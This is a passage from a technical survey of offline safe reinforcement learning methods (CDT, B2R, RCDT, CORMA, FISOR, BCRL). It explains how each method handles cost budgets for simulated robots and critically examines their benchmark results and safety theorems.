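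From this copy, the network learns to respond to the request for a return of 85 by doing what the robot did in episode B. The actual return is 70 and the cost is 6, so the policy misses the return target but stays within the budget. The program repeats this for many requests. It draws each budget at random between the lowest and highest recorded cost, then a return between the reward frontier at that budget and a chosen maximum.

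To test relabelling, Liu and colleagues held the requested cost fixed and raised the requested return. With relabelling, the actual return rose and then levelled off, and the cost stayed within the limit. Without it, the cost kept rising and eventually exceeded the limit.

After relabelling, the same cost-to-go has two meanings in the training data. A cost-to-go of 10 is followed by exactly 10 units of cost in the original records, but by 6 in the copy of episode B. *GAS* (2026) describes CDT as generating actions that approach both its reward and cost targets. Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the cost input should act as a ceiling throughout.

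Relabelling also gives a few episodes great influence. If a driver runs a red light and hits nobody, the trip is recorded as fast with no cost, and relabelling could present it as the best safe behaviour for hundreds of requests. To limit this, Liu and colleagues choose at random among episodes near the frontier, favouring the closest, so that no single episode supplies every copy. They also remove episodes with unusual combinations of return and cost, although this discards some genuine ones too.

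Liu and colleagues tested random selection and the filter on a simulated drone by mislabelling between 0.1% and 2% of high-cost episodes as low-cost and high-reward. On clean data, CDT's average cost was 58% of the budget. With random selection, it ranged from 31% to 86% and did not rise steadily with the share of mislabelled episodes. With the filter, it stayed within the budget until the share reached 2%, when it rose to 132%. The researchers warn that relabelling may still fail on extremely noisy data.

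### How tempting the data are

Liu and colleagues measure the difficulty of a dataset by taking the highest return among episodes with cost at or below the budget and subtracting the highest return among episodes with cost at or above it. For the four episodes above, this gives $70-90=-20$. A negative value means that the most rewarding recorded behaviour is unsafe, so a method that maximizes reward alone will tend to learn it. Without episode D, the highest return at or above the budget would be 60, the difference would be $+10$, and maximizing reward would lead to episode B.

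Liu and colleagues checked this on two tasks with three offline methods that ignore cost. On the full data, the methods' average costs ranged from 1.08 to 4.2 times the budget. They then removed the high-return episodes that exceeded the budget, which changed the sign of the measure, and trained the methods again. The average costs fell to between 0.28 and 0.97 times the budget. Each average covers only two tasks, and two of the six individual results were still over budget, by 3% and 19%.

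A policy can therefore look safe because unsafe behaviour earns little extra reward in its training data. To show that a method controls cost, a test needs data in which unsafe behaviour earns more reward than safe behaviour. All five tasks in the main experiment met this condition, though the difference was very small in one of them.

### The five-task experiment

Liu and colleagues tested CDT on five tasks from BulletSafetyGym. In the Run tasks, a car, a drone or an ant earns reward for moving fast between two boundaries and incurs a cost for crossing a boundary or exceeding a speed limit. In the Circle tasks, a car or a drone earns reward for following a circle and incurs a cost for every step outside the permitted area, which excludes part of the circle. The costs depend on position and speed, so these tasks do not test whether a robot avoids side effects such as breaking a vase.

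The data came from a safe reinforcement learning algorithm that learned by trial and error in the same simulators. Liu and colleagues raised its cost limit during training, from 5 to 80 on most tasks, so that the data would cover a wide range of costs and returns. They then thinned out similar episodes. CDT needed no new trials, but the algorithm that produced its data had already made many unsafe mistakes in simulation. Logs from a real machine run by careful operators might contain far fewer examples at each level of cost.

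The main test used a budget of 10, which allows costs in 10% of the steps on the drone's Run task, which lasts 100 steps, and in about 3% on the Circle tasks, which last 300. Each result is the average of 60 episodes on a task, 20 for each of three random seeds. A reward of 100 equals the highest return of any episode in the dataset, safe or not.

| Method | Average reward | Average normalised cost | Tasks over budget |
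|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 82.99 | 0.72 | 0 of 5 |
| CDT without the entropy term | 82.48 | 0.74 | 1 of 5 |
| CDT without relabelling | 84.97 | 1.54 | 5 of 5 |
| CDT with deterministic actions | 86.02 | 4.55 | 4 of 5, the fifth at 1.0 |
| Decision Transformer with a cost token | 86.37 | 4.42 | 5 of 5 |
| Imitation of safe episodes only | 71.04 | 0.39 | 0 of 5 |

Adding only a cost token to the Decision Transformer did not keep it within budget on any task. Relabelling made a difference on every task. Without it, the cost was 35% to 89% over budget, and with it the average reward was only about 2 points lower. The entropy term had little effect on the averages.

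The car's Run task raised the two largest averages considerably. In a 200-step episode of that task, the variant with the plain cost token incurred about 118 units of cost, and the variant with deterministic actions incurred about 175. Over the other four tasks, their average normalised costs were about 2.6 and 1.3. Both variants still performed worse than CDT, but the deterministic one typically exceeded its budget by less than its overall average of 4.55 suggests.

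Four earlier offline methods, each trained for the budget of 10, had average costs between 1.2 and 2.96 times the budget. One of them, CPQ, incurred almost no cost on some tasks and 9.67 times the budget on another. This fits the argument that errors in estimating cost can make a policy either unsafe or too conservative. CDT does not estimate a policy's total cost during training, because it computes every label by adding up recorded costs.

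CDT earned about 12 points more reward than a policy trained to imitate safe episodes, and Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that CDT does more than copy its data. But the imitator learned from all the safe episodes, including those with low reward, while relabelling steers CDT towards the best ones. Another imitator, trained on episodes near the Pareto frontier, went over budget on every task, and a third, trained on episodes near the budget, went over on two. From the paper's description, none of the imitators learned only from the best safe episodes, which would have been a closer comparison.

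### Changing the budget after training

In a separate test, Liu and colleagues held the requested return fixed and varied the budget without retraining. They compared CDT with a simpler network, trained by imitation, that took the current state and the budget as inputs. Its budget input stayed at the original value throughout the episode, so it had no running count of how much remained.

For budgets within the range of the recorded costs, CDT's actual cost rose and fell with the budget and stayed below it. The simpler network also adapted somewhat. The two differed more for budgets above that range. The simpler network's cost rose sharply on the car's Run task and its reward fell on other tasks, while CDT's cost and reward levelled off.

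This result supports the claim that one trained network can serve many budgets. However, the budgets tested outside the range of the data were looser than any recorded episode needed, and a policy can stay within a looser budget by behaving as it did before. An operator is more likely to want a limit stricter than the data cover, which would require the policy to find behaviour safer than any it has seen. Liu and colleagues state the goal only for budgets between the lowest and highest recorded costs, and they describe zero violations as still challenging.

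### What sixty episodes can establish

The results support the weakest of the four claims about a budget, that the measured average cost was within it. CDT's average cost on the drone's Circle task was 8.8, but most episodes could still have exceeded the budget slightly, and Liu and colleagues do not report how many did.

Even a perfect record would leave considerable uncertainty. Suppose a tester runs $n$ independent episodes and none exceeds the budget. If the true violation rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which the chance falls to 5%:

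$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 60 episodes, the bound is 4.9%. A delivery robot that exceeded its budget at that rate would do so on about five of every hundred trips. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 299 episodes without a violation, and lowering it to 0.1% would take 2,995. These episodes are easy to run in a simulator but can be expensive on a physical robot.

The 60 episodes on each task also came from three separately trained networks, and an operator would normally use only one. If one network completed its 20 episodes without a violation, the bound on its violation rate would be 13.9%. Combining all 60 episodes gives a bound on the average violation rate of the three networks, and one of them could still perform much worse than the others.

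All of these bounds assume that the robot will face the same conditions in use as in the test. Liu and colleagues used the same simulators for the training data and the test episodes, so their results give little information about how CDT would control a car with worn tyres or a drone in stronger wind. *Safe-CDT* reports that fixed targets for return and cost become brittle when conditions change and lead to violations. CDT also lacks rigorous safety guarantees, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

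The comparisons with other methods reflect the state of the field in early 2023. Later that year, *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by largely the same researchers, tested CDT on a wider set of tasks. CDT exceeded its budget on some of them, and its average cost was 78% over budget when the ant had to follow a circle.

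## B2R and RCDT: whether the budget is a target or a ceiling

An operator who sets a budget of 20 is satisfied if the robot incurs a cost of 20, 6 or 0. CDT does not learn that these outcomes are equally acceptable, because imitation trains the network to match the requested cost rather than just stay within the budget.

B2R (Boundary-to-Region), which Su and colleagues published in September 2025, addresses this mismatch by relabelling the records so that the cost-to-go becomes a ceiling. RCDT (Return-Cost Regularized Constrained Decision Transformer), which Bai and colleagues published in February 2026, addresses the same mismatch by keeping the original labels and adding terms to the training loss that discourage costly behaviour.

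### What perfect imitation would do

Bai and colleagues work out what CDT would learn from unlimited records with a network flexible enough to fit them. The loss is lowest when the network chooses each action as often as it occurred in recorded episodes with the same state and the same return and cost still to come. Let $\pi_\beta(a\mid s)$ be how often the recorded policy chose action $a$ in state $s$, and let $g$ be the requested pair of return and cost. Bayes' rule then gives

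$$\pi(a\mid s,g)=\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(g\mid s,a)}{P(g\mid s)} .$$

The numerator is the chance that an episode ends with exactly the requested return and cost after action $a$. The denominator is the same chance averaged over the recorded actions. The ideal policy therefore copies the recorded behaviour but favours the actions that most often led to that return and cost.

Suppose a delivery robot can take three routes, and the operator requests a return of 60 at a cost of 10. The careful route always earns 60 at zero cost. On the other two routes, any trip that earns 60 has a cost of at least 10.

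| Route | Share of recorded trips | Trips with return 60 and cost exactly 10 | Choice under exact matching | Choice if any cost up to 10 counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 60% | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| Middle | 20% | 20% | 40% | 13% |
| Careful | 20% | 0% | 0% | 67% |

The matching trips on the short route make up 6% of all records, and those on the middle route make up 4%. A policy that imitates these trips perfectly takes the short route 60% of the time and the middle route 40% of the time. It never takes the careful route, although that route earns the same return at zero cost.

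Su and colleagues also point out that few recorded episodes may have a total cost close to the budget, so a network that must match the budget has little to learn from, and small errors at the limit become violations. In their simplified driving task, which rewards speed but penalizes speeds above 10, a network that learned only from drives at exactly 10 kept overcorrecting and often exceeded the limit. B2R, which also learned from slower drives, kept a margin below it.

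### B2R: relabelling every safe episode

B2R trains a network for one budget $\kappa$. It first discards every recorded episode $\tau$ whose total cost $C(\tau)$ exceeds $\kappa$. In each remaining episode, it adds the unused part of the budget to every cost-to-go:

$$C'_t=C_t+\kappa-C(\tau).$$

For an episode with a cost of 6 and a budget of 20, the shift is 14:

| Point in the episode | Cost so far | Original cost-to-go | Cost-to-go after the shift |
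|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 6 | 20 |
| Midpoint | 2 | 4 | 18 |
| End | 6 | 0 | 14 |

The shifted label always equals the budget minus the cost so far, the same number the program computes when the robot is running. In the relabelled records, the further cost after a value of 18 can be anything from 0 to 18. With a budget of 10 in the delivery example, an ideal B2R policy would make the choices in the table's last column and take the careful route two times in three.

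CDT's older relabelling uses the same arithmetic on the costs but applies it only to added copies of some of the best safe episodes. The unsafe episodes and the exact cost labels therefore stay in the data. B2R replaces the cost labels of every safe episode and leaves the returns unchanged. Cost-to-go then has the same meaning throughout the data, but no examples remain of how to respond to an unachievable return. The operator still chooses the first return target, and if it is too high, the network must extrapolate, although it has no unsafe episodes to imitate.

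Su and colleagues also tried three other ways to make the labels start at $\kappa$. One multiplied every label by the same factor, $20/6$ (about 3.3) for the episode above. This sometimes earned more reward but led to more violations, probably because each unit of cost lowers the label by 3.3 in training but by only 1 in use. The other two spread the unused budget over the episode, either evenly or at random. All three beat training without relabelling on nine test tasks, but the constant shift gave the best balance of reward and cost.

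### Whether a new budget requires new training

In its main form, B2R loses CDT's distinguishing feature, the ability to change the budget without retraining. B2R's budget determines which episodes the filter keeps and how far their labels move, so changing it requires filtering the data and training again. Entering 10 into a network trained for a budget of 20 does not avoid this, because in the training data a value of 10 means that the robot has already used half its budget, and no episode starts that way.

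Su and colleagues tested an extension that restores some flexibility. They prepared separate filtered and shifted datasets for budgets of 10, 20 and 40, then trained one network on the merged data. An episode with a cost of 6 appears there three times, with labels starting at 10, 20 and 40. The labels are consistent because in all three datasets a label of 10 means that the rest of the episode incurs at most 10 units of cost.

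Su and colleagues compared this network with separately trained ones on three tasks. It stayed within budget in eight of nine combinations of task and budget, and in the ninth both networks went over. Its cost was higher than the separate network's in six of the nine. The test used only the three budgets from training, so it does not show whether the network would stay within a budget it was not trained on, such as 15. They present the extension as a proof of concept.

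### How well B2R keeps to its budgets

B2R's average normalised cost was below 1 on 35 of the 38 DSRL tasks, compared with 21 for CDT. B2R exceeded the budget on two tasks in which a car must follow a circle, with average costs of 2.14 and 1.90 times the budget, and on one in which an ant must do so, at 1.36 times. Su and colleagues attribute these failures to data in which high reward nearly always comes with high cost.

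The table shows average reward and normalised cost for each simulator. A reward of 1 equals the highest return in the dataset.

| Simulator | CDT reward | CDT cost | B2R reward | B2R cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium, 21 tasks | 0.54 | 1.06 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| BulletSafetyGym, 8 tasks | 0.68 | 1.04 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| MetaDrive, 9 tasks | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.62 |

B2R was safer but got less reward in the first two simulators, and it improved both safety and reward in the third. On some tasks it stayed within budget but accomplished very little. When a car had to press the highlighted button among many obstacles, B2R's cost was 62% of the budget, but its reward was −0.01.

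Much of the improvement in safety probably comes from the filter. Plain imitation of safe episodes, without a cost-to-go or relabelling, stayed within budget on 31 of the 38 tasks. But its rewards were lower than B2R's in all three simulators, and on MetaDrive it averaged 0.18 compared with B2R's 0.72. Su and colleagues removed B2R's parts one at a time on nine tasks. Removing relabelling raised the cost on nearly all of them and left the reward about the same. Without the filter, the cost rose markedly and varied more between training runs.

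The count of 35 tasks uses costs averaged over three budgets. On an easy driving task with sparse traffic, B2R's average cost is 0.70 times the budget. Su and colleagues also report this task's results for each budget separately. The networks trained for budgets of 10 and 40 stay within them, but the one trained for 20 incurs 1.08 times its budget.

An operator might get a similar result from CDT by requesting less than the real budget. Su and colleagues tested this on four tasks with requests of 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% of the budget. On a task in which a car follows a circle, CDT with a 70% request matched B2R's reward and had a cost of 0.61, compared with 0.68 for B2R. On a medium-difficulty driving task, requesting less made almost no difference, and CDT's cost stayed between 1.85 and 1.97 times the real budget. But in the paper's main comparison, CDT's cost on that driving task is only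 0.75. A gap this large within one paper means that how researchers run a baseline can matter as much as the method.

B2R also needs enough safe episodes. With a budget of 10 and only 5% of the safe data, its cost rose to about 2.5 times the budget on two circle tasks. With 20% of the safe data, its cost was within budget on both tasks but reached 2.57 times the budget on the medium-difficulty driving task.

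### A safety theorem with a gap

Su and colleagues state a theorem that bounds B2R's expected cost and its chance of exceeding the budget. The theorem assumes that the network implicitly forecasts the cost of each step with an average error of at most $\sigma$, and that the total forecast is at least $\delta/2$ below the budget. The network outputs only actions, so nobody can read these forecasts or measure $\sigma$ directly.

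The proof supports only a looser limit than the one stated. With a budget of 20 and $\delta=4$, the total forecast can be as high as 18. The proof then allows the accumulated error to reach 4, so it shows that the cost is probably at most 22, not 20.

Even as stated, the bound can be weak. It puts the chance of staying within budget at no less than

$$1-\exp\left(-\frac{(\delta-\sigma H)^2}{2HC_{\max}^2}\right),$$

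where $H$ is the number of steps and $C_{\max}$ the highest cost of one step. For 300 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step, $\delta=10$ and perfect forecasts, this is only 15%. The evidence for B2R is therefore its measured average cost.

### When a request can be trusted

Bai and colleagues prove a more general result about how closely the ideal policy from the formula above achieves the requested return and cost. It depends on three assumptions:

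- **Coverage.** From every starting state, the recorded policy has a probability of at least $\alpha$ of producing exactly the requested return and cost.
- **Near-determinism.** At each step, the reward, cost and next state follow a fixed rule, except with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$.
- **Consistent requests.** The targets count down by the reward and cost that the fixed rule predicts.

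Let $F_R$ and $F_C$ be the requested return and cost at the start, $J_R$ and $J_C$ the expected return and cost of the policy, and $M$ a constant whose value the theorem does not give. For an episode of $H$ steps, the theorem states

$$\mathbb{E}[F_R]-J_R\le M\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2,\qquad \mathbb{E}[F_C]-J_C\le M\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2 .$$

The factor $1/\alpha$ comes from the denominator in the imitation formula. When only a small share of episodes matches the request, dividing by that share magnifies any error caused by chance. In the proof, each of the $H$ steps adds an error of up to $\varepsilon(1/\alpha+1)$ to the probabilities of action sequences. A wrong sequence can change the return by up to about $H$, and multiplying this by the number of steps gives the factor $H^2$. Random events while the policy runs add another $\varepsilon H^2$.

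Suppose 5% of the recorded episodes match the request and each episode has 100 steps. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the error term is $0.001\times22\times10{,}000=220$, before multiplying by the unknown constant. If each step costs at most 1, no episode can cost more than 100, so the bound is uninformative. With $\varepsilon=0.00001$, the term falls to 2.2, which could be useful for a budget of 10, but random deviations must then occur in at most about one episode in a thousand. Safety-Gymnasium episodes last 1,000 steps, which would raise the term back to 220.

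The coverage condition is also strict. In a task where returns vary continuously, the chance of any exact return is usually zero, so $\alpha$ would be zero. The theorem fits best where returns and costs take a limited number of values. It still explains why combining a high return target with a low cost target can fail. If few episodes are both safe and successful, coverage is low and the guarantee is very weak.

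An example with an icy shortcut shows why near-determinism is needed. Every trip over the shortcut earns a return of 80, but one in five ends in a crash with a cost of 50, while the rest cost nothing. A longer road always earns 60 at no cost. If the operator requests a return of 80 at a cost of 0, only the crash-free shortcut trips match, so a policy that imitates them perfectly always takes the shortcut and has an expected cost of 10. B2R's filter has the same weakness. With a budget of 5, it discards every crash and keeps the crash-free shortcut trips as examples of safe driving.

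### Which direction the proof covers

The two inequalities have the same form, but the one for return is more useful. It limits how far expected return can fall short of its target, which is what an operator wants to know. The cost inequality limits how far expected cost can fall *below* its target. With a target of 10 and an error term of 2.2, the printed inequality requires an expected cost of at least 7.8. An expected cost of 50 would satisfy it, because $10-50=-40$ is below 2.2.

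In the appendix, Bai and colleagues prove only the inequality for return and write that the proof for cost "proceeds analogously". Several of the main steps limit the absolute size of an error. A version that used the absolute difference throughout would probably limit overspending as well, but they do not write it out. As printed, the theorem does not guarantee that the expected cost stays near or below the budget.

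The theorem also applies to idealised imitation rather than to the RCDT network. Bai and colleagues use it to argue that relying on the request alone is unsafe where coverage is low, and they designed RCDT's additional training terms to address this.

### RCDT: three changes to training

RCDT trains its network to minimize

$$-\sum_{\tau}\sum_t W_\tau\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t)\;-\;\eta\,\mathbb{E}[Q_R(s,a)]\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[Q_C(s,a)] ,$$

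where $o_t$ stands for the same inputs as in CDT. The first term is CDT's imitation loss with a weight $W_\tau$ for each episode. $Q_R$ and $Q_C$ are two additional networks that estimate the reward and cost still to come if the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$.

**Weighting.** Each episode's weight rises with its return and falls with its cost:

$$W_\tau=e^{\omega R(\tau)}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma(c_{\lim}-C(\tau))}} .$$

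The settings $\omega$ and $\gamma$ control how strongly return and cost affect an episode's weight, and $c_{\lim}$ is a reference cost. With $\omega=1$, $\gamma=0.5$ and $c_{\lim}=10$, an episode with a return of 0.6 and a cost of 4 has a weight of 1.74. One with a return of 0.9 and a cost of 20 has a weight of 0.016, so it affects training about 100 times less. With a budget of 10, B2R would remove the second episode, while RCDT keeps it, so some examples remain for an operator who later requests a budget of 20.

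The second term rewards actions for which $Q_R$ predicts a higher return. It counteracts the other changes, which tend to make the policy too cautious. Bai and colleagues chose its strength $\eta$ separately for each task, and choosing it for a physical machine would normally require test runs.

**Cost penalty.** The third term discourages actions that $Q_C$ expects to be costly. During training, the program adjusts its strength after each batch:

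$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\;\lambda+0.0003\,(\hat J_C-10)\}.$$

Here $\hat J_C$ is the average estimated cost still to come. If it stays at 15, $\lambda$ rises by 1.5 over 1,000 updates, and if it falls below 10, the penalty weakens. Ordinary constrained training uses the operator's budget as the reference value, but RCDT uses 10 on every task, whether the operator later requests 10 or 80. The penalty pushes the policy towards lower cost in general, and the cost-to-go input still has to adjust the policy to the particular budget.

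The reference value also differs from a budget for a whole episode, because the program averages the estimates over steps throughout the recorded episodes. If costs are spread evenly and later costs count in full, the average cost still to come is half the episode's total, so a level of 10 corresponds to a total of about 20.

Unlike CDT's loss, RCDT therefore treats cost and return differently. But it also depends on a learned estimate of future cost, which CDT avoids. If $Q_C$ underestimates the cost of an action that is missing from the data, the penalty for that action will be too weak.

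### What RCDT achieved

Bai and colleagues tested RCDT on 34 DSRL tasks with three budgets and five random seeds, and reran CDT for comparison. They used each trained network for all three budgets.

| Simulator | CDT reward | CDT cost | RCDT reward | RCDT cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium, 17 tasks | 0.55 | 1.09 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| BulletSafetyGym, 8 tasks | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
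| MetaDrive, 9 tasks | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

RCDT had a lower average cost and a higher average reward in every simulator. The number of tasks within budget rose from 23 to 29. The comparison leaves out the collection's four Button tasks. Su and colleagues reported that CDT exceeded its budget on all four by 57% to 68%.

RCDT still exceeded the budget on average in five tasks: two car circle tasks (2.14 and 2.46 times the budget), the ant circle task (1.19), and the level 2 Goal tasks for Point (1.78) and Car (1.62). On the first car circle task, it was less safe than CDT, whose cost was 1.78 times the budget. Another nine tasks had average costs between 0.95 and 0.99 times the budget, so each was either close to the limit at all three budgets or over at least one of them.

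The Goal tasks are the most relevant to side effects, because their default cost at level 2 includes hitting vases. The table combines results from the two papers, which score reward and cost in nearly the same way.

| Task | B2R reward | B2R cost | RCDT reward | RCDT cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Goal level 1 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Car, Goal level 1 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
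| Point, Goal level 2 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 1.78 |
| Car, Goal level 2 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 1.62 |

At level 2, B2R stayed within budget but earned about half as much reward as RCDT, which exceeded the budget by more than 60%. The two methods did not run under identical conditions. CDT's cost on the level 2 Goal task for Point, for example, is 1.34 in one paper and 2.01 in the other. But the difference between B2R and RCDT is larger than this discrepancy, and it fits their designs. B2R trains only on episodes within budget, while RCDT reduces the influence of episodes over budget and also favours high reward.

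Bai and colleagues describe the cost penalty as essential, but they tested RCDT's parts separately on only three speed-limit tasks. CDT was already far below its budget on all three, with costs of 0.30, 0.22 and 0.03. Adding the weighting and value terms raised these costs to 0.82, 0.54 and 0.08, and then adding the penalty lowered them to 0.46, 0.45 and 0.01. The penalty therefore reduces the extra cost of seeking reward on these tasks, but the test doesn't show whether it can make an unsafe policy safe.

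A second set of tests gives better evidence of robustness. Bai and colleagues removed high-return episodes from the data for five speed-limit tasks, or kept only episodes with the highest and lowest returns. Across 30 reduced datasets, CDT exceeded its budget twice, with costs of 1.64 and 1.50. RCDT stayed within budget on all 30, although its highest cost was 0.94.

### Changing conditions and several budgets

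B2R and RCDT both need the operator to set a return target at the start of an episode, so they could also be affected by the brittleness that *Safe-CDT* reports for fixed targets. A return that a robot can achieve safely on a dry floor may require unsafe speed on a wet one. Subtracting the reward earned so far does not correct a target that was too high from the start.

*CORMA*, from October 2026, replaces the operator's return target with a prediction that the system updates at every step. It is designed for tasks with several budgets at once, such as one for collisions and one for driving too fast. Each constraint has its own small network, which predicts the return still achievable given the state and the remaining budget for that constraint. Each network learns only from episodes with a low cost for its constraint and a relatively high return. Another network, the router, sets the weight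 of each prediction.

The method combines the predictions as bell curves, so a more certain prediction counts for more. Suppose the collision network predicts a return of 60 with a variance of 25, the speed network predicts 80 with a variance of 100, and the router gives them equal weight. The combined prediction is centred on 64, closer to the more certain one. A final network takes a return drawn from this curve, together with all the remaining budgets, and chooses the action. This network uses Mamba, an architecture whose computing time grows more slowly with input length than a transformer's.

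*CORMA* reports results on ten tasks, two with two constraints and eight with three. The score for each task is the normalised cost of whichever constraint came out worst, averaged over test episodes. All ten scores were below 1, between 0.89 and 0.98. A version of CDT with one cost-to-go for each constraint scored below 1 on one task, as did a similar adaptation of CoPDT (Constraint Prioritized Decision Transformer), another sequence model from 2026. Both adaptations come from the *CORMA* paper, since the original methods handle a single constraint.

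The separate predictions account for much of the improvement. Without them, the Mamba network stayed within all its budgets on four of the ten tasks. A version that kept the predictions but replaced Mamba with a transformer did so on six. In another test, a drone followed a circle under combinations of budgets missing from the training data. *CORMA* reports that the method kept all three average costs within budget even for the combinations furthest from the training data, while the other methods' violations grew with distance from it.

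## Budget-conditioned reachability: updating the budget during an episode

CDT, B2R and RCDT give the network the remaining budget and subtract each cost as it occurs. This tracks how much more cost the robot may incur, but not how much it can no longer avoid. For example, a car with 10 units left may already be unable to avoid a crash with a cost of 20. Reachability methods estimate the unavoidable harm from each state and use the estimate to choose which actions to allow. The methods in this section learn their estimates from recorded episodes, whereas formal verification computes reachable sets with a proof.

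### The worst moment ahead

FISOR, the method of Zheng and colleagues, covers tasks in which no violation is acceptable. A function $h(s)$ measures how badly state $s$ breaks the safety rule. It is positive when the state breaks the rule and zero or negative otherwise. FISOR's value function gives the worst violation still to come under the best available policy:

$$V_h^*(s)=\min_{\pi}\ \max_{t}\ h(s_t),\qquad s_0=s .$$

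If this value is zero or less, the state is feasible, meaning that some policy can keep the system safe at every later step. If the value is positive, every policy will eventually break the rule.

Suppose a car must stay at least 2 metres from a wall, so $h$ is 2 minus the distance in metres. Two cars are each 10 metres from the wall, so both have $h=-8$. The first needs 6 metres to stop, so it stops 4 metres from the wall and its value is −2. The second needs 9 metres, so it stops 1 metre from the wall and its value is 1. The second car's state is infeasible, although the car has not broken the rule yet.

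An ordinary cost budget of zero would express the same aim, but Zheng and colleagues argue that it works badly with learned estimates. Total cost is never negative, so a safe state has a true cost of zero, and even a small overestimate makes it look unsafe. $V_h^*$ can be well below zero for a safe state, so a small overestimate need not make the state look unsafe.

To learn the values from records, FISOR also estimates $Q_h(s,a)$, the worst violation to come if the system takes action $a$ first. For each recorded step from $s$ to $s'$, training moves the estimate towards

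$$(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\{h(s),\,V_h(s')\},$$

where $\gamma$ is just below 1. This is close to the larger of the present violation and the worst one after it. $V_h(s')$ should reflect the best next action, but a search over all actions might pick one that is missing from the data and wrongly looks safe. FISOR therefore learns $V_h$ only from recorded actions, using a squared error that gives more weight to the lower estimates.

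Suppose the records for a state contain two actions equally often, with estimated worst violations of −2 and 4. If the lower estimate is weighted 0.9 and the higher one 0.1, the state's value is $0.9\times(-2)+0.1\times4=-1.4$, and the state counts as feasible. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the value rises to 0.4 and the state counts as infeasible. The boundary of the safe region therefore depends partly on a training setting.

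When an action's outcome is random, training with a squared-error loss introduces another error by moving $Q_h$ towards the average value of the possible outcomes. If an action is equally likely to lead to a state with a value of −4 or one with a value of 2, the average is −1. The action then counts as safe, although it leads to a violation half the time.

Once FISOR has these estimates, it trains a diffusion model to choose actions. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until an action remains. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses the same value function to define its safe region.

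### Zero violation as an aim

FISOR aims for zero violation, but that aim doesn't prove that the trained policy achieves it. Bai and colleagues include FISOR in their comparison on 34 DSRL tasks:

| Simulator | FISOR reward | FISOR normalised cost | Tasks over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium, 17 tasks | 0.42 | 3.81 | 6 |
| BulletSafetyGym, 8 tasks | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0 |
| MetaDrive, 9 tasks | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0 |

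Four circle tasks, with costs between 10.5 and 18 times the budget, account for most of the first average. The average over the other 13 Safety-Gymnasium tasks is 0.65. The other two failures are the Goal tasks for Point, where the cost is 5.38 times the budget on level 1 and 1.67 times on level 2.

Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, report that FISOR met the safety requirement in every DSRL task they evaluated. Differences in tasks, budgets or training may explain part of the disagreement. Bai and colleagues ran some rival methods themselves and took results for others from earlier papers. They also average over three budgets per task. The choice of budget matters because FISOR's training objective does not include one. For example, a policy that incurs 10 units of cost fails with a budget of 5 but passes with a budget of 20.

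A normalised cost below 1 is also a weaker standard than zero violation. In Bai and colleagues' results, FISOR's average cost rounds to zero on only 9 of the 34 tasks. On a task where a one-legged hopper must keep to a speed limit, the cost is 32% of the budget, which the benchmark counts as safe even though the hopper broke the limit.

### The least cost still to come

FISOR has no setting for an operator who can accept some cost. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, extend reachability to a budget for total cost. Their method, BCRL (Budget-Conditioned Reachability RL), replaces the worst violation with the least expected cost still to come:

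$$Q_C^*(s,a)=\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t c_t\ \Big|\ s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big],\qquad V_C^*(s)=\min_a Q_C^*(s,a).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ gives later costs less weight. $V_C^*(s)$ is the smallest expected cost that any policy can achieve from state $s$, and $Q_C^*(s,a)$ is the smallest if the policy takes action $a$ first. With a remaining budget of $\delta$, the policy may choose only actions for which $Q_C^*(s,a)\le\delta$.

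Suppose a robot can choose among three actions whose lowest possible future costs are 2, 8 and 15. A remaining budget of 10 allows the first two, and a budget of 5 allows only the first. The policy chooses among the allowed actions according to reward. Because the allowed actions at a given position depend on the remaining budget, BCRL adds the budget $\delta$ to the state $s$ and learns a policy for the pair $(s,\delta)$.

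Training can estimate the least cost without using reward, so it does not need a multiplier to keep rebalancing the two. CDT also takes the budget as input, but it learns which actions preceded a given cost in the records, whereas BCRL compares the budget with the lowest cost that could have followed. If careless drivers usually crashed after an action, BCRL still allows that action when a careful driver could have continued safely.

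### When chance decides the cost

If nothing depends on chance, BCRL can use the subtraction rule. After a step with cost $c$, the budget $\delta$ becomes $(\delta-c)/\gamma$, where dividing by $\gamma$ corrects for discounting. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that a deterministic policy then satisfies the cost limit exactly when it always takes allowed actions.

Subtraction can fail when an action has several possible outcomes. Suppose there is no discounting, and the robot has a budget of 10 and considers an action with no immediate cost. Half the time the action leads to a lucky state, where the least future cost is 0, and half the time to an unlucky state, where it is 20. The least expected cost is 10, so the budget allows the action.

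The step had zero cost, so subtracting it leaves a budget of 10 in both states. In the lucky state, the policy may use all 10 units to gain reward. In the unlucky state, no action is within the budget, and even the lowest-cost policy incurs 20. The expected cost can therefore reach 15.

BCRL sets the new budget to the least future cost in the state the robot actually reached, plus whatever was spare before the step:

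$$\delta'=V_C^*(s')+\frac{\delta-Q_C^*(s,a)}{\gamma}.$$

Here nothing was spare, because the budget and the least expected cost were both 10.

| State reached | Least future cost | Budget after subtraction | Highest expected cost | Budget after BCRL's update | Highest expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlucky | 20 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
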